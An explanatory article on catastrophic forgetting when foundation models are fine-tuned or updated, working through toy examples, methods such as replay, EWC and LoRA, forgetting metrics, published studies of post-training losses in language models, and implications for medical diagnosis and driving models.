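# Catastrophic forgetting in foundation models and its consequences for medical diagnosis and autonomous driving

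## What catastrophic forgetting is, and why updating a model can cause it

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's earlier abilities caused by training it on something new. A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Because all the network's abilities share the weights, a change that improves one ability can damage another, and ordinary training does not check for this.

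Catastrophic forgetting matters more now because of foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The broad training is called pretraining, and it gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, such as one hospital group's scans or video from one maker's cars, and it changes some or all of the model's weights. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets with little or no access to the earlier ones. It suits a diagnostic model that must handle a new scanner every year, or a driving model that its maker extends country by country.

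Industry has mostly avoided catastrophic forgetting by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, despite the cost, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). A hospital or car maker that adapts somebody else's foundation model can rarely do this, because it has neither the pretraining data nor the computing budget. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of an October 2025 seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues called retraining from scratch unsustainable even for the field at large and noted that adaptation often leads to catastrophic forgetting.

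In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that training a neural network on new material can quickly erase what it learned before. Researchers already knew that new training would disturb old learning, but they expected the damage to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that involve a two. Within five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they fell to 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people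 who memorise a second list of word pairs lose the first list only gradually. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports the same rapid loss in networks that had to recognise items they had met before. The networks' ability to tell old items from new ones also did not rise steadily with training, and sometimes fell.

### A model with two weights

A very small model can show the mechanism. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should produce 2. The weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B also has one example, in which the input (1, 0) should produce 3.

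Training then continues on B alone, starting from (1, 1). The second input in B is zero, so $w_2$ does not affect the error, and training changes only $w_1$, from 1 to 3. The new weights (3, 1) fit B exactly, but the output on A has gone from 2 to 4.

| Training | Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B only | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
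| A and B together | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| A, then B with an equal penalty on both weights | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |

The third row shows that the model is large enough to hold both tasks, so its size does not explain the forgetting. The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, and training on the two examples together finds them. Van de Ven and colleagues note that real networks that forget their first task under sequential training can likewise learn both when the training interleaves them. Training on B alone misses (3, −1) because B's data contains no information about A.

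The example is too pessimistic in one respect. Its two weights and two requirements allow exactly one joint solution, which lies some way from the old setting, whereas a large network has a great many settings that perform equally well. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that one of the good settings for B is therefore probably close to the old setting for A. Early evidence also suggested that broad initial training helps. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which pretraining on random samples from a highly regular domain eliminated the interference. It is unclear how far these findings apply to foundation models. Kanan and colleagues write that the field still has to study when scale alone limits forgetting and when developers have to intervene.

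### Replay, regularisation and adapters

Replay mixes some old data, or generated substitutes for it, into the new training data. In the two-weight model, replay keeps A's single example and alternates it with B's. Suppose each step makes the smallest change to the weights that gets one example exactly right. From (3, 1), a step on A gives (2, 0) and a step on B gives (3, 0). The next two steps give (2.5, −0.5) and (3, −0.5), the two after that give (2.75, −0.75) and (3, −0.75), and the weights converge to (3, −1).

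Van de Ven and colleagues call replay perhaps the most widely used approach, and think it may be necessary for large and complex problems. Fairly small amounts of old data can be enough, since keeping a skill usually takes less training than acquiring it. Obtaining the old data is harder. Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Continual learning in medical image analysis*, point out that privacy rules may limit access to earlier patients' images to a short period or forbid it. A generative model can produce substitute data, but good generators are hard to train on complex data.

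Regularisation does without the old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. While training on B, it minimises

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2 .$$

Here $L_B(w)$ is the error on task B with weights $w$, $w_i$ is the $i$-th weight, and $a_i$ is that weight's value after training on task A. $F_i$, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the error on A would rise if the weight moved. The developer sets $\lambda$, the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more for task A.

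In the two-weight model both inputs of task A equal 1, so both weights matter equally and $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$ and half the squared error as the loss, the quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac12(w_1-3)^2 + \tfrac12(w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12(w_2-1)^2 ,$$

and the minimum lies at (2, 1). The output on A is 3 where it should be 2, and the output on B is 2 where it should be 3. The result is wrong by 1 on both tasks. Changing $\lambda$ does not rescue it. The error on A is $2/(1+\lambda)$ and the error on B is $2\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which add up to 2 whatever the strength. A stiffer spring protects A at B's expense. This is the trade-off between stability, which means keeping what the model could do, and plasticity, which means being able to learn something new.

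The diagonal causes the error because it treats each weight as if it acted alone. It penalises moving $w_2$ from 1 to −1 even though that move exactly offsets the rise in $w_1$. The full matrix also has entries for pairs of weights, which make the penalty $\tfrac12\big((w_1-1)+(w_2-1)\big)^2$. This is zero whenever the two changes cancel, and the minimum is then (3, −1), the right answer. But a full matrix needs an entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights, so developers have to use the diagonal or a compromise between the two.

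EWC works better in practice than the toy example suggests, mainly because real weights differ in importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network retained much of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly, whereas EWC let it do both. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant human-level play on all ten. Agents trained the ordinary way never reached a total of 1, while the EWC agents learned several games. A replication under the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on two digit-recognition benchmarks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

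A developer's statement that it used EWC is by itself little assurance against forgetting, because the outcome can depend on how $F$ was computed. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, observes that the original EWC paper does not specify how to compute $F$, that later papers rarely do, and that several different implementations are in circulation. If one computes $F$ in the two-weight model from the gradient on A's actual target, the gradient at a perfect fit is zero, so the penalty vanishes and training ends at (3, 1) again.

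Adapters take another route. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ (here matrices, not tasks) are thin enough that their product has far fewer free numbers than $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a developer must store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

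LoRA can cause forgetting even though $W_0$ never changes. In the two-weight model, suppose the weights (1, 1) are frozen and a trainable pair that starts at (0, 0) is added to them. Training on B changes the added pair to (2, 0), so the sum is (3, 1) and the output on A goes from 2 to 4, as in the earlier example. Removing the adapter restores the output of 2, but that helps only if the system can tell which inputs should go through the adapter and the developer keeps it separate from $W_0$. Hu and colleagues recommend merging $BA$ into $W_0$ for speed, after which every input passes through the changed weights.

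Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, measured forgetting in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. They fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics and tracked its accuracy on three sets of commonsense and science questions, which served as a proxy for the unavailable pretraining data. Plain LoRA scored 24.8% on mathematics and 60.9% on the commonsense and science questions. Adding an EWC-style penalty on the adapter's weights raised the commonsense and science score to 64.9%. The mathematics score was 24.0%, and its difference from plain LoRA was within the spread of the three runs. Penalizing all adapter weights equally gave 65.7% on the commonsense and science questions but lowered the mathematics score to 18.4%, much as in the digit experiments.

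The result is weakened by the fact that the importance estimates came from the same three datasets used to measure forgetting, although an estimate from just one of them also reduced the losses on the other two. A richer approximation that keeps some interactions between weights brought no further gain, so the method that works perfectly in the toy example did not carry over. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, still reported substantial forgetting when LoRA is used for continual learning. They suspect this is partly because adapters spread their changes over far fewer directions than their size allows.

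### Putting a number on the loss

The usual measure is backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined. After training on each task, the developer tests the model on all of them. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks,

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

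In words: for each earlier task, take the accuracy at the very end, subtract the accuracy right after the model learned that task, and average the differences. Take two tasks with these invented accuracies:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | 15% |
| After training on task 2 | 60% | 80% |

BWT is 60 − 90 = −30 percentage points. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean later training helped an earlier task. The final average accuracy of 70% can hide this loss, because a model that ended at 80% and 60% would have the same average.

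Lopez-Paz and Ranzato applied the measure to 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the images rotated by a different angle. A network trained on the tasks in order, with one pass through each, had a BWT of −0.08 (on a scale where 1 is 100%). Increasing the training to five passes per task lowered BWT to −0.40 and final average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.43. The same network reached an accuracy of 0.89 when trained on all the data shuffled together. EWC reached 0.61, with a BWT of −0.11. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, which stores old examples and alters any weight change likely to raise the error on them, matched the accuracy of shuffled training, with a BWT of −0.02.

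Calculating BWT requires a list of earlier tasks, a test for each, and a score from before the update. No such list exists for a foundation model, because pretraining produces abilities that nobody has enumerated. BWT therefore leaves out losses in abilities that nobody measured. Kanan and colleagues describe the available benchmarks as extremely expensive to run and say they cover only a sparse sample of what these models can do. Testing can easily cost more than the fine-tuning did.

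### Forgetting, distribution shift and update regression

When a hospital's diagnostic model gets worse, the cause may be distribution shift rather than forgetting. Distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives in use, and it can lower performance even when the model has not changed. Kumari and colleagues give medical examples. A model trained to recognize breast cancer in tissue with one standard stain may do badly on the same tissue with another. The correct answer can also change, as it did when new findings changed which chest X-rays doctors associated with COVID-19. In the two-weight model, if the correct answer to input (1, 1) changes from 2 to 4, the model that was never updated becomes wrong, while the one that forgot task A happens to be right.

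Running the old and new versions of a model on the old version's original test set can distinguish distribution shift from forgetting. If the old version's score has held up but results in the clinic have fallen, the data has changed. If the new version scores lower than the old one, the update caused the decline. In practice the two problems are linked, because distribution shift is a common reason for updating a model, and updating it brings the risk of forgetting.

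Update regression is the broader term for anything that worked in the old version of a model and fails in the new one, whatever the cause. (*FlipGuard* (2024), a paper on language models, uses the term more narrowly, for failures on the same task after an update.) The standard measure comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2020), which defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases in the test set. Suppose an old model reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly and its successor reads 920 correctly. If the successor fixed 50 of the old model's errors but misreads 30 scans that the old model read correctly, accuracy rose by two percentage points and the negative flip rate is 3%.

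Forgetting is only one cause of negative flips. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports that Yan and colleagues found a significant number even between two models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a high rate after developers went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the old and new data together. Replay would not have been the remedy there, because the training already included the old data. The cause of the flips matters for choosing a fix, but much less for deciding whether to release the new version. For that decision, it is sensible to run every new version on a fixed collection of critical cases, a practice that *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) borrows from software engineering.

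### What an update does to old test results

Most medical and driving models in service are locked, meaning that their weights do not change in use. The maker replaces them only by releasing a new version, and device regulators have their own rules for such releases. A locked model cannot forget anything while in use. Forgetting normally happens earlier, during the training that produces the next version, and reaches patients or passengers when that version is released. It can therefore be checked for between training and release.

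Updating a model can cause three kinds of loss. An adapted model can lose abilities from its pretraining, for instance when a general model gets better at reading one type of scan but worse at answering ordinary questions about it. Successive updates can undo earlier tasks, so that the release for a fourth hospital performs worse at the first. Either kind of training can also weaken safety behaviour, such as refusing a harmful instruction or reporting a hazard. Kanan and colleagues note that how much it matters to forget facts, reasoning ability or core behaviours may depend on the application, and that large systematic comparisons are still missing.

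All three create the same difficulty for whoever has to approve the new version. A test result is evidence about the particular weights that produced it. Last year's results count in favour of this year's model only if the training in between left the tested behaviour unchanged, and forgetting means that it did not. In the two-weight model, version (1, 1) passed its test on task A. Version (3, 1) gets a perfect score on a new test of task B, but the earlier pass on A is no evidence that this version can still do A.

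Even a small update can cause forgetting. In the two-weight example, only one weight changed, and the model still failed at task A. At the seminar that Kanan and colleagues document, Joost van de Weijer reported catastrophic forgetting in image-generating models on three measures, even after updates that required only small changes to the weights. Rare conditions seem especially likely to be forgotten. Kumari and colleagues warn that a model may specialise in frequent, newly introduced classes at the expense of older and less frequent ones, which often have the fewest examples in a test set.

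Repeating every old test on each new version would renew the evidence for the behaviour those tests cover, but Kanan and colleagues consider full evaluation computationally prohibitive when updates are frequent. The alternative is to argue, with evidence, that the update could not have affected the behaviour in question. If the update is confined to a separate adapter, developers can argue this for inputs that bypass the adapter, because those inputs still run through the old weights. That argument depends on the component that selects which inputs bypass the adapter, so that component needs its own tests.

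## A question-by-question test of what language models lose in later training

A developer who repeats every old test but compares only the average scores can still miss forgetting, because a model that loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others has the same average as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared language models question by question, before and after further training. They ran both models in almost 30 pairs on 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains, from abstract algebra to world religions. They did not train the models themselves, and companies and research groups had already released most of them. An expanded version under the same title, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), adds mathematics problems without answer options and several checks on the method.

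### Counting losses and gains separately

Averages treat questions as interchangeable, and facts are not. Knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, as Harmon and colleagues put it. They therefore count two kinds of change. For question $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the old model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let $b_i$ be the same for the new model. With $N$ questions,

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(1-b_i), \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-a_i)\,b_i .$$

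$F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, which is the same as the negative flip rate. $G$ is the share that went from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues call $G$ "backward transfer", but "gains" is a clearer name because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer (BWT) subtracts losses from gains. The change in average accuracy is $G - F$.

The two approaches give very different results in practice. Qwen2.5-Coder is a version of the open model Qwen2.5 that its maker trained further on code. At 7 billion weights, it lost 7.6% of the questions and gained 6.2%, so an average would show a drop of only 1.4 points. On common-sense questions, it lost 9.0% and gained 13.8%, so the average rose.

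### Correcting for guesses

Those figures already include a correction for guessing. On a multiple-choice test, a model can pick the right answer by chance the first time and a wrong one the second, which an uncorrected count would record as a loss.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. A random pick is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$, so a model with accuracy $p$ owes $(1-p)/(k-1)$ of its score to luck. At 80% on four-option questions, that is 20% divided by 3, or 6.7%, and the model really knows 73.3% of the answers. To estimate how many losses come from luck, Harmon and colleagues multiply the old model's share of lucky answers by the new model's error rate. With $p$ for the old accuracy and $q$ for the new,

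$$C = \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{k-1}, \qquad F_{\text{corrected}} = \max(F - C,\ 0), \qquad G_{\text{corrected}} = \max(G - C,\ 0).$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. Then $C = 0.2 \times 0.3 / 3 = 0.02$. If no question improved, $F$ is 10% and the corrected loss is 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from their formula.) If 4% of the questions did improve, $F$ is 14%, the corrected loss is 12%, and the corrected gain is 2%.

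The correction is probably too small, because it assumes that a question the old model guessed is no more likely than any other to be answered wrong later, and hard questions tend to stay hard. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, and further training doesn't change its knowledge, it scores 70% both times. But a quarter of its guesses are right the first time, and three quarters of those are wrong the second time, so it loses $0.4 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 7.5\%$ of the questions. The formula subtracts only 3%, so the remaining 4.5% looks like forgetting even though the model forgot nothing.

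Real models probably do better than this, because they often repeat the same wrong answer instead of making a new guess each time. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training behind Intellect-2, a model with 32 billion weights, barely changed it, so its corrected losses and gains of 1.3% and 1.4% give an idea of the noise. Smaller models guess more, so they could show more noise.

The count can also err in the other direction, because a model that has forgotten an answer will sometimes guess it correctly, and no loss is recorded. In the fall from 80% to 70% accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing drops from 73.3% to 60%, a larger loss than the 8% that the corrected count shows.

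### Losses by type of training

The pairs cover several kinds of later training. Domain pretraining continues the first stage on a large body of specialised text, such as code. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, using examples of requests and good responses. Reasoning training teaches it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives losses and gains for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, as corrected percentages of all questions. Harmon and colleagues call a loss below 10% low, one between 10% and 20% moderate, and one above 20% high.

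| Later training | Model | Lost | Gained | Largest loss in one subject group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 | Culture, 10.9 |
| Domain pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 | Liberal arts, 20.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | Culture, 16.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | Culture, 25.3 |
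| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | R1-Distill-Llama | 9.3 | 15.4 | Culture, 29.0 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | Culture, 12.1 |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 | Culture, 16.4 |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 | Common sense, 22.1 |
| Large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 | Culture, 49.9 |

Most of these losses are low or barely moderate, and instruction tuning and reasoning training usually gained more answers than they lost. The gains were largest in mathematics. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, correctly answered 54.8% of the mathematics problems that had no answer options after previously getting them wrong, and lost 5.4% of questions overall. Harmon and colleagues think much of the gain from instruction tuning reflects knowledge the pretrained model already had but could show only when given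 a carefully written prompt.

The specialised mathematics models did much worse. Qwen2.5-Math lost a fifth of the liberal-arts questions, which include history, law and philosophy. Its instruction-tuned version lost 21.4% of all questions. OpenMath2 did worst. Its accuracy on the culture questions, corrected for guessing, fell from 79.1% to 6.5%. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on one or two subjects generally lost more than models trained on a mixture. No similar factor explained the differences across the whole group of models trained on large datasets.

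The losses in "culture" and "knowledge" need careful reading because the tests cover less than those names suggest. The culture group has two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The knowledge group combines general facts with object counting and a reading test. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests partly by similar patterns of forgetting, so some of the contrast between groups results from the grouping itself. Medical exam questions belong to the science group, where Qwen2.5-Instruct lost 5.4%. That is reassuring about the model's grasp of textbook medicine, but it is little evidence of how well the model would read scans.

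Larger models generally lost less. The s1.1 models lost 7.7% at 7 billion weights, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. The trend is less obvious for Qwen2.5-Coder, which lost 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest. But the larger models had answered more questions correctly before the training, and as a share of those correct answers, the loss fell steadily from 13% to 9%. Larger models did not lose less in every subject. In the knowledge group, Qwen2.5 lost 6.8% of the questions after instruction tuning at 3 billion weights, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. A developer can't assume that a larger model is safe to update without checking the subjects that matter.

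Harmon and colleagues also tested a cheap remedy called model merging, which averages the weights of the old and new models:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}} .$$

Merging needs no old data or further training, but it did not work reliably. Blends of OpenThinker3 with the model it came from lost 26% to 34% of the questions on a general-knowledge benchmark, relative to that earlier model, and often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with its pretrained model also caused losses. Merging had modest success only with the first OpenThinker model, where a blend that was four fifths the older model lost 3.6% of the questions relative to that older model and gained 4.6%.

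The likely reason is how far training had moved the weights. The change was about 20% of the size of the original weights for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder, but only 1.8% for the first OpenThinker. Averaging two sets of weights that are far apart can produce weights that work for neither model. This is a hypothesis, since it is based on only three merged pairs. Harmon and colleagues also note that earlier successes often merged eight or more models.

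### Why an earlier study found severe forgetting

Two years earlier, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, had found severe forgetting that grew with model size. They trained models of 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining, and writing headlines. Each stage used only the data for that task. After each stage, they tested the models on general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the original score, averaged over the five stages.

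The table gives the results for BLOOMZ, an open model that comes in several sizes. The scores are percentages of correct answers before the first task and after the last.

| Weights | Knowledge, before and after | Forgetting | Reading, before and after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2, 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8, 27.3 | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7, 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7, 30.1 | 24.3% |
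| 3 billion | 30.0, 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3, 31.4 | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1, 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8, 33.1 | 26.8% |

The knowledge questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Every model ended close to that score. The smallest started only two points above it and had almost nothing to lose, while the largest started eight points above it and could fall further. Luo and colleagues offer this explanation themselves. Their knowledge results therefore show that models of every size lost nearly all their advantage over guessing, but not that larger models forget more easily.

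The reading questions also have four options, and subtracting the 25% expected from guessing reverses the trend in those scores. The smallest model fell from 11.8 points above chance before training to 2.3 afterwards, losing 81% of its above-chance score. The largest fell from 23.8 points to 8.1, a loss of 66%. Correcting for guessing therefore removes most of the disagreement with Harmon and colleagues about model size.

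The disagreement about severity remains, because losing two thirds of a skill is severe. The two studies examined different kinds of training. Luo and colleagues trained models on one narrow task after another with no general material, whereas most of the models Harmon and colleagues tested were meant to be broadly useful. When Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 general instruction examples into the training of LLaMA-7B, its score on one group of knowledge questions fell from 34.7% to 30%, rather than to 26.8%. Selection probably matters too, since a company is unlikely to release a model that has visibly lost its general abilities.

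For a hospital or a car maker, the older study, by Luo and colleagues, may be the better guide. Training a general model on one narrow dataset, without general data, is closer to what they did than to how a large company builds a new product. Results from the mathematics and code models in the newer study also support this view. But Luo and colleagues tested only one order of tasks, on models that are now old and weak, so their percentages should not be applied to current models.

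### Changed answers and lost knowledge

Some answers counted as lost changed by chance rather than because the model forgot something. Harmon and colleagues had the models generate text by picking each next word at random from the likely ones, as chatbots usually do, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. They ran every test at least three times and reported the spread. A stricter count, using only questions on which two runs of each model agreed, gave much the same pattern. A developer can measure this noise by running the old model twice and counting how many answers change.

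Answer format is a bigger problem. When asked for the letter of the correct option, one code model gave a number, and others put the answer inside Python code. A program that looks for a letter marks such answers wrong. The pretrained code models appeared to forget a great deal when Harmon and colleagues gave them an ordinary chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. When they had another language model read the answers, the apparent loss shrank for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, which sometimes produced random text in several languages, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

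How much a change of format matters depends on the use. A doctor reading the screen may find the right answer inside a block of code, but hospital software built to read a single letter will miss it, so the update has broken something that worked. This is an update regression even if the model has lost no medical knowledge, though the remedy may be a better prompt or software that accepts more formats instead of new training.

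Another difficulty is that in some of the pairs the prompt changed along with the weights. Harmon and colleagues gave pretrained models a few example questions with answers, but gave instruction-tuned models only an instruction. This is a sensible way to get the best out of each, but some of the losses after instruction tuning could come from the missing examples. The comparisons between two instruction-tuned models do not have this problem, and their losses also ranged from very small to high. Even with identical prompts, a wrong answer may mean only that the knowledge has become harder to reach.

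Counting right and wrong answers also measures only part of what a model does. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built a wider set of tests, called CapTrack, and applied it to models with up to 80 billion weights. Besides lost knowledge, they found pronounced changes in robustness and in default behaviour, which is how a model responds without specific instructions. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative changes, although it appeared fairly harmless in the question counts. They found no remedy that worked for every model.

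### How a better average can hide a rare loss

The same arithmetic applies to a diagnostic model. Suppose a hospital tests an old and a new version on 1,000 scans, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Ten of the scans show a rare emergency. The old version detects nine of them and the new one detects five.

| | Scans | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare emergency | 10 | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
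| All other scans | 990 | 891 (90%) | 915 (92.4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |

The new version misreads 80 scans. The old version might have read all of them correctly or none of them, so a rise in average accuracy from 90% to 92% is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 lost scans.

Comparing the versions scan by scan gives the correct number of lost scans but can still hide missed emergencies. If 30 scans are lost, $F$ is 3% whether four of them are missed emergencies or all 30 are trivial. The hospital has to sort the lost scans by condition to see that, in the first case, the model lost four out of ten emergencies. Correcting for guessing would be a mistake here because the model's errors are not random picks. When it is unsure about a rare emergency, it will usually answer that there is none, since that is nearly always right. Harmon and colleagues name medicine among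 the fields where such hidden changes are risky, because users may rely on how a model has handled similar queries before.

The new version reads 24 more ordinary scans correctly but misses four more emergencies. If missing an emergency is more than six times as bad as misreading an ordinary scan, the update does more harm than good, despite its higher accuracy.

Ten emergencies are too few to be sure of this. If the update had no real effect on emergencies, so that each changed result was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all four changes would be losses one time in 16. The hospital should treat the result as a warning and test more emergencies before it decides. It should collect emergency cases deliberately, because at one emergency per 100 scans, an ordinary sample would need 10,000 scans to include 100 emergencies. The hospital also needs the old version's result for each scan,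 or a copy of the old version that still runs, because a stored average cannot show which patients the update would fail.

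## The dispute over which training choices cause forgetting

Comparing released models shows how much they forgot, but not which training choice caused the loss. Since 2025, several groups have looked for the cause by training the same model in different ways. The dispute began when the first studies found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes far more forgetting than reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers, such as reports that radiologists have written. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A hospital usually has plenty of example reports but no automatic way to grade new ones, so SFT is the easier choice.

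### How far the outputs move

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software command for a request), and a robot model to pick up a can. They trained many versions with each method, using different settings. When RL and SFT models scored equally on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models had lost many of theirs, most of all after training on mathematics.

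The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model and the new one, measured on prompts from the new task. For one prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)} ,$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the old model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the same for the new model. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it becomes large if the new model rarely gives answers that the old one gave often. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the first two are correct:

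| | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 2 (correct) | Answer 3 (wrong) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| New version X | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.31 |
| New version Y | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.15 |

For version X, the sum is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.75} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.15} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.31$. Both new versions are right 90% of the time, but Y has moved much further from the original. RL tends to produce something like X, because it starts from answers the model already gives and rewards both correct ones. SFT produces something like Y if all the examples use answer 2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, RL ends at the version closest to the original of all the versions that always answer correctly.

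One test of whether KL divergence predicts forgetting used a small network that had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so many different patterns of answers could be perfect. The test measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to recognise. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while curves based on how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

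The researchers next worked out which set of correct labels would change the small network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers it taught the network to give, and SFT could have the same advantage with the right examples.

A developer can measure KL divergence on the new task without testing earlier abilities, but it is best used only for screening. It tracked forgetting less closely in language models than in the small network, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a shift on the new task damages old abilities or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

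### Training on the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar result in *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested other abilities. After SFT on general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points on the others. After RL, it gained 14.6 points on the same task and lost none on the others.

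Chen and colleagues examined several differences between RL and SFT separately. RL usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their experiments. A simpler form of RL learned less but still caused far less forgetting than SFT. They concluded that the source of the training answers mattered most. RL uses answers from the model in its current state, which researchers call on-policy training, while their SFT runs used answers from a larger model.

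SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached its usual accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than full RL, but the developer still needs a way to recognise a correct answer.

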